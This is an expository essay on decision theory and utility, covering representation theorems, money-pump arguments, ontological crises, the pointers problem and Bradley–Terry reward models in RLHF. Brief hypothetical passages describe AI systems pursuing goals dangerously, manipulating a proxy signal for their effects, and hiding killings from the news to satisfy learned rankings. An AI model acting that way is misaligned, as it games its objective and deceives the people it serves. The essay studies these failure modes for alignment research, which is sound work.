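Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised a related problem. Preferences that fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities.

Elliott works through Zynda's construction, which we can apply to the repair example. If the person gives a probability of 0.6 to there being no hidden fault and 0.4 to there being one, the expected utility is 1.8 for the report "working" and 1.6 for the report "broken". We then replace each probability *p* with the number *c* = 9*p* + 1, which gives 6.4 and 4.6. These aren't probabilities, because they add up to 11 while certainty gets 10. Instead of calculating expected utility, we add up *c* · *u* − *u* over the states. The reports then score 16.2 and 14.4, exactly nine times their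 expected utilities, so the person's ranking is the same.

For a constructivist, the two sets of numbers are equally good descriptions of one ranking. A realist has to say whether they describe different minds. Elliott's answer, which he calls structural realism, compares them to measurements of length. If we lay two rods end to end, we normally add their lengths, but we could replace each length *m* with 10 to the power *m* and multiply instead. Physical laws would be written differently on the new scale, but they would describe the same rods. Elliott thinks Zynda's numbers similarly describe the same mind in a different format.

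Other rival descriptions, which Savage excluded by assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state, give the person different beliefs and values. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 to there being no fault, but cares 1.5 times as much about what happens if there is no fault and two-thirds as much about what happens if there is a fault. Their scores for the two reports are again 1.8 and 1.6, so they make the same choices as the first person, even though they think there probably is a fault. Elliott's test is whether a fixed rule converts each number in one description into its counterpart in the other. No such rule exists here, because a utility of 3 would have to become 4.5 in one state and 2 in the other.

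If Elliott is right, two people can have the same preferences but differ in what they believe and value, so utility is more than a summary of preference. But we can use his test only to determine when two descriptions are equivalent, not which of two rival descriptions is true of a given person.

### Mental states as scientific posits

Dietrich and List argue for treating preferences and utilities as real. Scientists normally accept that something exists, at least provisionally, if their best theories require it and they have no independent reason to doubt those theories. Physicists accepted electrons on these grounds without seeing them. The best theories of economic decision-making require states that play the roles of belief and preference. So if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that people have such states.

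This argument is unaffected if choices are the only evidence. Palaeobiologists use fossils to study how life evolved, and economists can likewise use choices to develop theories about minds.

Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are available, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may have preferences about apples in particular social settings, follow a rule of politeness, or want the host's approval. All three explanations can fit the choices, but they involve different experiences, and the guest could give a different answer under each if asked for a reason. They may also lead to different predictions in other situations.

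A behaviourist can accept further choices as evidence, but has to deny that two explanations could differ if they made the same predictions about every possible choice. This denial is hard to believe when the two explanations are politeness and a wish for approval.

The comparison with electrons supports belief in the states that the best theory requires, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that psychologists have found other theories that predict human choices better than expected utility does. Dietrich and List's argument may therefore support the reality of beliefs and desires, but not of utilities whose expected value people maximise. Thoma also disputes that the detailed preferences in economic models play the role of desires.

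### Deriving preferences from utilities

A theory that puts utility first still has to explain why anyone should maximise expected utility. One traditional answer is that over enough independent choices, total utility is very likely to be close to total expected utility. But nobody makes infinitely many choices, and a policy that is good over a long series may include bad individual choices.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, instead takes probabilities and utilities as given and works out which preferences they require. He starts from a restricted version of dominance, the principle that one ought to prefer an act that turns out better whatever happens. He then adds conditions under which one ought to be indifferent between two acts. If one ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, one ought to prefer A to C, so each new condition extends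 the required preferences to more pairs of acts.

Dominance and indifference can together produce expected utility. Suppose a bold repair has utility 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while a careful repair has utility 2 either way. Neither dominates the other. But suppose one ought to be indifferent to moving utility from one state to an equally likely one. Moving 1.5 from heads to tails turns the bold repair into an act with utility 1.5 either way. The careful repair dominates that act, so one ought to prefer the careful repair to the bold one.

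Easwaran checks that later additions never reverse an earlier preference. He proves that the preferences he derives are consistent, whereas Savage assumes that an agent's preferences are. Easwaran's theory yields every preference that expected utility yields, and some that expected utility can't. For example, someone entering heaven might be able to choose how good each of infinitely many days will be. One sequence of days seems better than another if it is better on all but finitely many days, but no assignment of real numbers to the sequences reproduces this ranking.

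The method also lets a theorist change one part without starting again. Someone who thinks the common Allais choices are rational could reject the condition about moving utility between equally likely states but keep dominance. With a representation theorem, they would have to find new axioms and prove a new theorem.

Easwaran shows that utility can coherently come before preference, but he starts with utilities and doesn't explain where they come from. For probabilities, he can rely on philosophers such as James Joyce, who derive them from the aim of having accurate beliefs, without mentioning choice. Utility has no equally clear source outside preference. An artificial agent is an easier case, because a programmer can write its utility function before it chooses anything.

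### Reading a mind from its choices

The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson hoped to show that facts about behaviour settle what a person believes and wants. They imagined a radical interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including what she is disposed to do, but nothing about her mind. The interpreter would work out her preferences from her choices, then use a representation theorem to find her beliefs and desires. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation theorem fails the interpreter in at least one of three ways.

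The interpreter may be left with several incompatible answers. Lewis and Davidson relied on Jeffrey's theory, in which Karla ranks propositions by how much she would welcome learning that they are true. If the desirability of no news is set at zero, her ranking fixes the product of each proposition's probability and desirability, but not the two numbers separately. Suppose Karla will either win a promotion, keep her present job or lose it. Both sets of numbers below fit the same ranking.

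| Proposition | Probability, first reading | Desirability, first reading | Probability, second reading | Desirability, second reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Promotion** | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| **Same job** | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| **Job loss** | 0.5 | −1.8 | 0.05 | −18 |

The two readings also agree about combinations, such as "promotion or job loss". But on the first reading Karla thinks she is more likely to keep her job than to win a promotion, and on the second she thinks the reverse. If there is a fact about which outcome she thinks is more likely, we can't learn it from her preferences.

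Stronger axioms can remove this ambiguity, but then the theorem no longer applies to ordinary people. Savage's version requires preferences about acts with the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two such acts are enough. But even with only two, if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is implausible that she needs such a preference to have any beliefs.

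A theorist can also add information about Karla, but the interpreter may not be able to get it. Joyce assumes that Karla judges some propositions more likely than others, and that no one can derive these judgements from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if we have chicken, there will be white wine" and "if we have beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but can't offer her a choice that reveals which conditional she would rather have true.

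Hattiangadi and Stefánsson direct this trilemma at people who want to explain minds in terms of behaviour. A behaviourist economist, who never claimed to discover Karla's real beliefs, can accept all of it. The trilemma also does not rule out learning what Karla wants by asking her, because a person who shares her language has evidence that the radical interpreter lacks.

### Every policy maximises some utility

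The ambiguity gets much worse if utility can depend on a whole history, including the agent's own actions. Let *p* be any policy that specifies one action for each situation, and define

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in the history *h* is the one that *p* prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows *p* gets utility 1 whatever its environment does. No policy can get more than 1, so *p* maximises expected utility. Any policy with some chance of departing from *p* has expected utility below 1, so *p* does not merely tie with every other policy, as it would if every history had the same utility.

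An assistant that reports "broken" whenever the tests pass and "working" whenever they fail maximises expected utility for the function that gives 1 to histories in which it always does this and 0 to all others. The axioms still restrict how an agent may rank lotteries over histories, but we can't find a violation by watching what the agent does.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this result in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) to reply to an argument that a highly capable AI system would avoid exploitable behaviour, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerously. The last step fails because a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed systems for other reasons, but that would be a prediction about people rather than a consequence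 of the theorems.

We can avoid the triviality by restricting what counts as a different outcome. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice says his preferences aren't circular, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Broome allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences therefore avoid circularity only if it is rational to care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home. Similarly, if the robot would give up something valuable to keep twitching, and there is no reason to care about twitching, no utility over properly described outcomes fits its behaviour.

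Broome's restriction is a problem for anyone who wants to begin with preferences alone, because it requires us to know what it is rational to prefer before we can tell whether someone's preferences are consistent.

Favouring simple utility functions avoids that judgement. Zynda mentions simplicity as one consideration that could single out a representation as the true one. A utility function that copies a complicated policy is as long as the policy and predicts nothing new, whereas "the program works" is short and predicts what an agent will do in many situations. But simplicity doesn't rule out the twitching robot, because "every action is a twitch" is also short.

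### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments seem to offer a firmer constraint, because they concern losses rather than the tidiness of a description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, defends them in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a trader has circular preferences among three pizza toppings and pays a penny for each swap. He argues more generally that agents who can't be seen as maximising a consistent utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than an alternative in every way they care about.

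The money pump argument depends on knowing what the agent cares about. Someone who enjoys swapping pizza slices loses nothing by paying to do it. If utility can depend on the whole history, we can always describe the circular trader as someone who enjoys swapping. So we can conclude from a money pump that something has gone wrong only if we have already decided that pizza and pennies matter to the agent and swapping doesn't.

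The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection to the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He points out that the theorems people usually cite in its support, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, give conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. They don't show that agents who violate the axioms will choose strategies worse than others available to them.

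Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a programme that teaches two people to read and a health project that helps two people reach the age of sixty. It would still have no preference if the teaching programme wasted a little money, although it prefers the programme without the waste. It might swap the programme without the waste for the health project, then swap the health project for the wasteful programme, and so end up with something it likes less than what it started with. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, and this policy doesn't require it to rank the health project against either version of the programme.

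Thoma makes the same kind of exception, noting that an agent that violates the axioms risks a sure loss unless it uses fairly sophisticated strategies to avoid one. A defender of Completeness can answer that, after the first swap, the agent behaves as if it ranked the health project above the wasteful programme. But this apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers, since the agent might have kept the wasteful programme if it had started with it. The agent had no complete ranking beforehand for a utility function to represent.

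### Values and reasons behind preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, which challenges a starting point that both sides often share. Someone may value kindness, honesty and beauty without ranking every situation that involves them. When they have to choose, they consider which values apply and what reasons those values give them, and form a preference for that occasion.

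Some of Thoma's evidence supports this view, although she defends the behavioural reading. She cites research suggesting that people typically form their preferences on the spot when psychologists ask for them, unless the options are very simply described. Her explanation of the choice of tea also relies on a more general desire to stay calm.

Someone who starts from preferences is therefore starting from the result of an earlier process. A person who picks one report over another may do so because it is more honest, clearer or merely shorter. The choice doesn't show which reason it was, so it is a poor guide to what the person would choose when honesty and brevity conflict. Axioms don't help, because they require preferences to be consistent but not to have good reasons behind them.

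Starting from utility doesn't avoid the problem. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the repair example make a working program worth exactly twice as much as a true report, but a person can value both without having such an exchange rate. A designer who writes down the numbers then decides something that the person's values left open.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align AI systems with standards appropriate to the systems' social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A software assistant would then report faults because honest reporting is part of its job, even to a user who would rather hear that the program works.

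## Worlds or propositions: what a utility function is defined on

Possible worlds are convenient for stating a theory of utility because each one specifies everything an agent could care about. But nobody has examined a whole world, and people had values long before they knew about atoms, which a complete description of our world would include. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in which an agent assigns numbers directly to propositions, such as "the program works", without assuming complete worlds exist.

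### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view he calls reductive utility. He hadn't seen anyone defend it in print, but he thought many people took large parts of it for granted. It combines three claims:

- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which configuration is the actual one.
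- A utility function that gives each world a number represents a rational agent's preferences.
- The utility function is computable, meaning that a program can work out the utility of any world as precisely as we like.

The physical picture is attractive because a list of facts about particles or fields seems to settle everything else. If utility depends on these facts, an agent can care about things it will never observe, such as a hidden fault in a repaired program. Anyone who knew all the physical facts would have nothing left to be uncertain about and could work out the utility, so if there are moral facts, they must follow from the physical ones. But if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

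The case for computability is that an agent has to use its utility function. If the function is a module in the brain, and the brain is a kind of computer, it's hard to see what an uncomputable utility function would be.

### A button that no program can score

Demski gives an example of simple preferences that break the computability requirement. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, one per day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button. A program can score the world 0001000… by reading along until it finds the 1, but if the string is all zeros, the program searches forever and never returns a score.

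A cleverer program can't avoid the problem. Suppose a program could score every world to within one point. Given the string of all zeros, it would have to output a number close to −10 after reading only finitely many digits, say the first million. If the agent instead presses the button on day 1,000,001, the program reads the same million zeros and outputs the same number, but the correct score is 10. Adding the agent's source code to the description of the world doesn't help in general, because no general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever take a given step.

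The same argument applies to any utility that depends heavily on facts a program might have to search for indefinitely. A defender of reductive utility may welcome this restriction because it excludes the button preferences, which make an agent always willing to wait one more day, so that it can end up waiting forever. It also excludes the St. Petersburg game, in which the possible prizes grow without limit and the expected prize is infinite.

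But an agent can choose without scoring whole worlds. It needs only expected utilities, which can be easy to compute even when the utilities of worlds are not. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. The expected utility is 0. If day 1 passes without a press, the probability that the agent will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

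The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Demski's essay, shows that this result depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose we choose a computer program at random on the first day, by tossing a coin for each bit of its code, and the button is pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. We can compute the probability of a press by any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. Running the programs for longer gives ever better lower bounds, but never shows how many of the unfinished programs will eventually halt. In this case the expected utility is as uncomputable as the utilities of worlds.

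Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities at all, since researchers don't yet thoroughly understand agents with computable ones.

Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't let someone easily exploit it by betting against it. He admits that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. Its designers might strongly object to this result, even though the agent's beliefs would be coherent.

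### When the physics changes

Even a computable utility function can lose its meaning if the agent changes its mind about what the world is made of. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, which would leave the old function without an input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what exists.

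One option is to define utility on the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the agent's effects on its environment. The agent may try to manipulate a signal that stands in for those effects.

His own proposal is to translate the utility function. A map φ takes each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one, and the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to:

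U′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · U(*o*), summed over all old states *o*.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the opposite direction. If we translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back, the result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and each model should predict the other's observations. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

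De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches mapped the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and the squares next to the ends to their old counterparts, and it split the middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The translated function gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

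The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If the original goal had been to stand on the third square from the left, the same map would give utility 1 to the fourth square of the new corridor, which is next to the right end, and about 0.5 to the third. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same place, so the designer had no reason to say which one mattered. Nothing in the structure of the two models shows that the designer wanted the square next to the right end.

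De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. An agent that always kept its original model would avoid the crisis, because its utility function would always apply. But it would have to explain every new discovery in the old terms, and might become increasingly confused.

### The pointers problem

People's values also depend on their models of the world, which creates a problem for anyone trying to help them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considers a person who maximises expected utility using a causal model. Most of the things she cares about are latent variables, which she doesn't observe directly but infers from her senses using the model. For example, she wants a stranger to be happy, not just to smile, and she may never find out whether he is.

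An AI system might try to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. If one world contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, she ranks it as highly as a world without the genocide, though she would much prefer the second. If some pictures show mass graves and she ranks those worlds low, the system may conclude that killings should be kept out of the news. She could rank the system's possible actions instead, but this works only if she can predict their effects. She may not even have the concepts to understand some actions, just as people before modern science lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

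It seems the system should aim at the things she values rather than at her estimates of them, but she may value something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. If the system uses her model of the world, it will predict poorly, but a better model contains no ghosts, so part of her utility function would have no input. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" should mean.

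He thinks some variables do have counterparts. The concept of a tree fits a pattern found all over the Earth, and studying one tree tells us something about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern, so a translation between models can try to match the concepts that fit it.

The person in Wentworth's example cares about how things really are, including things she will never observe, but the inputs to her utility function are not physical configurations. Reductive utility does not distinguish caring about how things really are from having a utility function defined on physical configurations.

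### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to the same propositions. Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) sets out the theory for economists. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B are among them, so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The agent ranks every proposition except the impossible one.

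Jeffrey's name for the utility of a proposition is desirability. It is the expected utility of learning that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, and P is the agent's probability function,

Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the repair example, suppose the person thinks there is a 0.45 chance that the assistant will correctly report "working" and a 0.05 chance that it will incorrectly report "working". These possibilities have desirabilities 3 and 0, so "the assistant reports 'working'" has desirability (0.45 × 3 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 2.7.

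The algebra has no smallest elements, so the agent can always divide a proposition, however detailed, into two more specific ones. Broome illustrates this with "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which Savage had used as an example of a consequence. The swimmer might or might not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown. The desirability of the swim therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks cramp is, and the desirability of a swim with cramp depends on how likely the agent thinks drowning is. In this theory, the desirability of every proposition depends on the agent's beliefs.

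Because nobody can consider everything at once, Savage applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions made for a single decision, such as whether to break another egg into an omelette. But a small world can leave out facts that affect the value of its outcomes. The value of a swim, for example, depends on whether the swimmer gets a cramp. Someone who uses several small worlds needs a way to keep values consistent across them. The desirability formula provides one, because the value of a coarse proposition has to equal the weighted average of the values of its parts.

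A defender of complete worlds can fairly reply that we can use a function defined on worlds without picturing every world, just as we can use the function *x*² without picturing every number. But a person still has to work out the function's values, and most people find it easier to compare "a swim" with "a walk" than to compare two complete histories of the universe.

Jeffrey and Bolker, like Savage, start from a ranking and derive the numbers from it. The ranking must be complete, transitive, and satisfy a technical continuity condition. The algebra must also be complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any set of its members. The derivation depends mainly on two further axioms.

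Averaging requires a disjunction of two incompatible propositions to lie between them in the ranking. If someone would rather learn that tomorrow will be sunny than that it will rain, then "sunny or rainy" must be better news than rain and worse news than sun. If two incompatible propositions are equally good, their disjunction must be equally good. Averaging rules out propositions with probability zero, because the disjunction of such a proposition with another would have the same value as the other alone.

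Impartiality provides a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose someone assigns desirability 1 to both rain and snow and 3 to sun, and thinks rain and sun each have probability 0.2 and snow has probability 0.6. If they learn "rain or sun", the chance of sun is 1/2, so the news has desirability 2. If they learn "snow or sun", the chance of sun is only 1/4, so the news has desirability 1.5. Their preference for "rain or sun" therefore shows that they think rain is less likely than snow. If they thought rain and snow equally likely, they would be indifferent between "rain or sun" and "snow or sun". Impartiality requires this test for equal probability to give the same result whatever proposition replaces sun, provided that it is incompatible with rain and snow and that the person isn't indifferent between it and them.

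This explanation assumes that the person averages utilities by probability, which is what the axioms are supposed to prove. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, but points out that Savage's fourth axiom has the same fault. In *The Logic of Decision*, a set of notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

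Bolker proved that any ranking that meets these conditions has a probability function and a desirability function that fit it. The proof doesn't need Independence, and a similar-looking principle for disjunctions fails. As an example, Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, describes preferring a billion dollars to fine weather next week, but preferring "nuclear war or fine weather" to "nuclear war or a billion dollars". Suppose war has probability 0.01 and desirability −1,000, fine weather has 0.5 and 1, and the money has one in a million and 100. "War or fine weather" then has a desirability of about −19, and "war or a billion dollars" almost −1,000, because if either war or the money comes, it will almost certainly be war. A lottery could give war the same chance in both cases, but Jeffrey's theory uses the probability that the agent actually gives each proposition.

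### Why the numbers are not unique

A ranking of propositions does not determine the probabilities or the desirabilities, as Karla's preferences about her job illustrated. It contains less information than a ranking in Savage's theory because the agent never ranks gambles with arbitrary probabilities. For a simpler case, suppose A is the proposition that a repaired program has no hidden fault.

| Proposition | Probability, first reading | Desirability, first reading | Probability, second reading | Desirability, second reading |
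| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| **Not A** | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| **A or not A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, the person thinks a fault is as likely as not, and on the other, they think it is less likely but mind it more. On both readings, the person ranks A first, the certain proposition "A or not A" second, and "not A" last.

The readings also agree about every more detailed proposition. If the certain proposition has desirability 0, we can obtain new probabilities and desirabilities from the old ones by

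P′(X) = P(X) · [1 + *c* · Des(X)]

Des′(X) = *a* · Des(X) / [1 + *c* · Des(X)],

where *a* is positive and *c* is any number that keeps every probability positive. The table uses *a* = 1 and *c* = 1/2, and the same values turn the first reading of Karla's preferences into the second. The new probabilities are still probabilities, because P and the product P · Des both add up over incompatible propositions. The ranking stays the same because Des′ always rises with Des.

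If we don't set the desirability of the certain proposition to 0, the general transformation is

Des′(X) = [*a* · Des(X) + *b*] / [*c* · Des(X) + *d*]

P′(X) = P(X) · [*c* · Des(X) + *d*],

where *ad* − *bc* is positive, the factor *c* · Des(X) + *d* is positive for every proposition, and the factor is exactly 1 for the certain proposition. If *c* is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the scale and zero of desirability change, as in Savage's theory.

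Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* turns this algebra into a picture. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability. The arrow for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their arrows. Changing *c* tilts the picture without changing the order of the slopes.

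One of Demski's examples shows how much this can change the description of an agent. Someone has to take a left or a right path without knowing which of two worlds they are in. At first, each of the four combinations of path and world has probability 1/4.

| | Left World | Right World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Go left** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Go right** | −1 | 0.5 |

Going left has desirability 0.25 and going right has −0.25, and neither is evidence about which world the person is in. With *a* = 1 and *c* = −1/2, the desirabilities become about 0.29 and −0.22, so going left is still better. But the probability of Left World is now 2/7 if the person goes left and 2/3 if they go right. With the new numbers, the person has the same preferences but thinks their choice of path is evidence about the world.

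Some readers of the essay doubted that this shows anything deep about probability. One argued that if we start with preferences alone, we have no reason to call one of the two quantities a probability. Another favoured deriving probabilities from conditions on belief before introducing utility, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did.

Extra judgements about which propositions are more likely can make the probabilities unique, and so can preferences with no upper or lower limit on desirability. Without those limits, a positive *c* would give a sufficiently bad proposition a negative probability, and a negative *c* would give a sufficiently good one a negative probability, so *c* must be 0. But Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for desirability to be unlimited in both directions.

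### Beliefs about one's own acts

The agent with the button had to estimate how likely it was ever to press it. Savage's theory doesn't allow this, because it gives an agent probabilities for states of the world but not for its own acts. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, argue that a theory of agents who see themselves as part of the world should include every proposition the agent can think about, even those about itself, and leave out anything the agent is certain can't happen. Savage's theory violates the first requirement by leaving out probabilities for acts, and the second by making the agent rank impossible acts. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will press the button" is an ordinary proposition with a probability and a desirability.

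Critics object that if acts are ordinary propositions, the theory confuses evidence with causes. Broome discusses a game in which you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. You get 5 if both of you are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only your twin is. You think alike, so suppose your twin has a 0.9 chance of choosing as you do. Acting nicely then has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does. Most people therefore think a self-interested person should be nasty.

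Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory works well as an account of value, even if it gives the wrong advice about what to do. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely, because your twin would probably do the same. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein separate the framework, which represents beliefs and desires, from the rule for choosing an act, so someone can keep Jeffrey's propositions and choose by causal effects instead of desirability. Joyce (1999) proved a Bolker-style theorem that also supports causal decision theory.

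Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, think an agent shouldn't have probabilities for its own acts while deciding what to do. Herrmann disagrees, but he finds a different gap in Jeffrey's theory. "It will rain" and "I will take an umbrella" are propositions of the same kind, and Jeffrey's axioms don't explain how the agent recognises that it can choose only the second.

### Kosoy's reply and Demski's concession

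Jeffrey's theory seems well suited to an agent whose theory of physics may change. If the agent assigns a desirability directly to the proposition "the program works", it doesn't have to calculate that value from the positions of atoms, and can keep it after learning that atoms are not basic. Demski treats tables and quarks alike, because an agent infers both from experience.

Kosoy agrees that changes of ontology are a serious problem for reductive utility, but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. In her review of Demski's essay, she objects that it doesn't specify what language the agent uses to build its propositions or how observations should change their desirabilities. Someone would have to define both and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, an agent that discovers a fifth square needs desirabilities for new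 propositions about it, and many different assignments satisfy the axioms. Wentworth's problem also remains, because a system meant to help someone still has to match the propositions in that person's model with those in its own.

Kosoy also argues that we can solve the ontology problem without giving up utility functions. She proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and its utility depends, roughly, on which computations the universe runs. A computation can remain the same when physicists revise their account of the matter that carries it out. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has a drawback, the monotonicity principle, under which, roughly, an agent can't consider it bad for an extra computation to run.

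The choice between worlds and propositions is also less stark than it appears. Herrmann points out that we can recover a utility function on worlds that fits the desirabilities, even though every proposition in Jeffrey's algebra can be divided further. Jeffrey wrote down such a function in *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977).

Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy by combining three separate points. An agent can have beliefs about propositions without having beliefs about complete worlds, and it can assign utilities to propositions directly. If it does, it is less strange for the matching utility function on worlds to be uncomputable, because the agent never has to evaluate that function. Kosoy's random program is a difficulty only for Demski's point about computability. Someone who insists on computable utilities can still start from propositions.

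## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker all start from a complete and consistent ranking. Someone training an AI system usually has only some thousands of choices between pairs of options, made by people who sometimes contradict each other and themselves. A reward model turns these choices into a score for every option, including options nobody has compared.

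Engineers call the usual procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a language model, it has five steps:

1. The model generates two or more responses to each of many prompts.
2. Evaluators say which response they prefer.
3. Engineers assume a choice model, which links the probability of each choice to the scores of the options.
4. They fit the scores by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
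5. They train the language model, which is now the policy, to produce responses with high scores.

Lambert says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in theory justifies representing preferences with a single function, but that its assumptions are doubtful here. For example, an evaluator's preferences may shift over a long session, but the reward model is fitted as if each judgement were independent.

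### From noisy choices to scores

If evaluators always chose the option with the higher utility, their choices would reveal only the order of the utilities. To estimate the sizes of the gaps as well, the choice model assumes that separate random noise is added to the evaluator's utilities for the two options, *u*(A) and *u*(B), in each comparison. The evaluator picks the option with the higher total.

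The probability of choosing A depends on how the noise behaves. A convenient assumption is that it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Let *d* = *u*(A) − *u*(B). If the noise for A is *x*, the evaluator chooses A when the noise for B is below *x* + *d*, which has probability exp(−e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᵈ⁾). Averaging this over every value of *x*, weighted by its density e⁻ˣ · exp(−e⁻ˣ), gives

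P(A over B) = ∫ e⁻ˣ · exp(−e⁻ˣ(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) d*x*.

If we substitute *t* = e⁻ˣ, this becomes the integral of exp(−*t*(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) over all positive *t*, so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) = σ(*u*(A) − *u*(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the utilities are the same. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their utilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

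The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B stays the same whatever other options are available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used the version with Gumbel noise to study consumers' decisions, such as how to travel to work.

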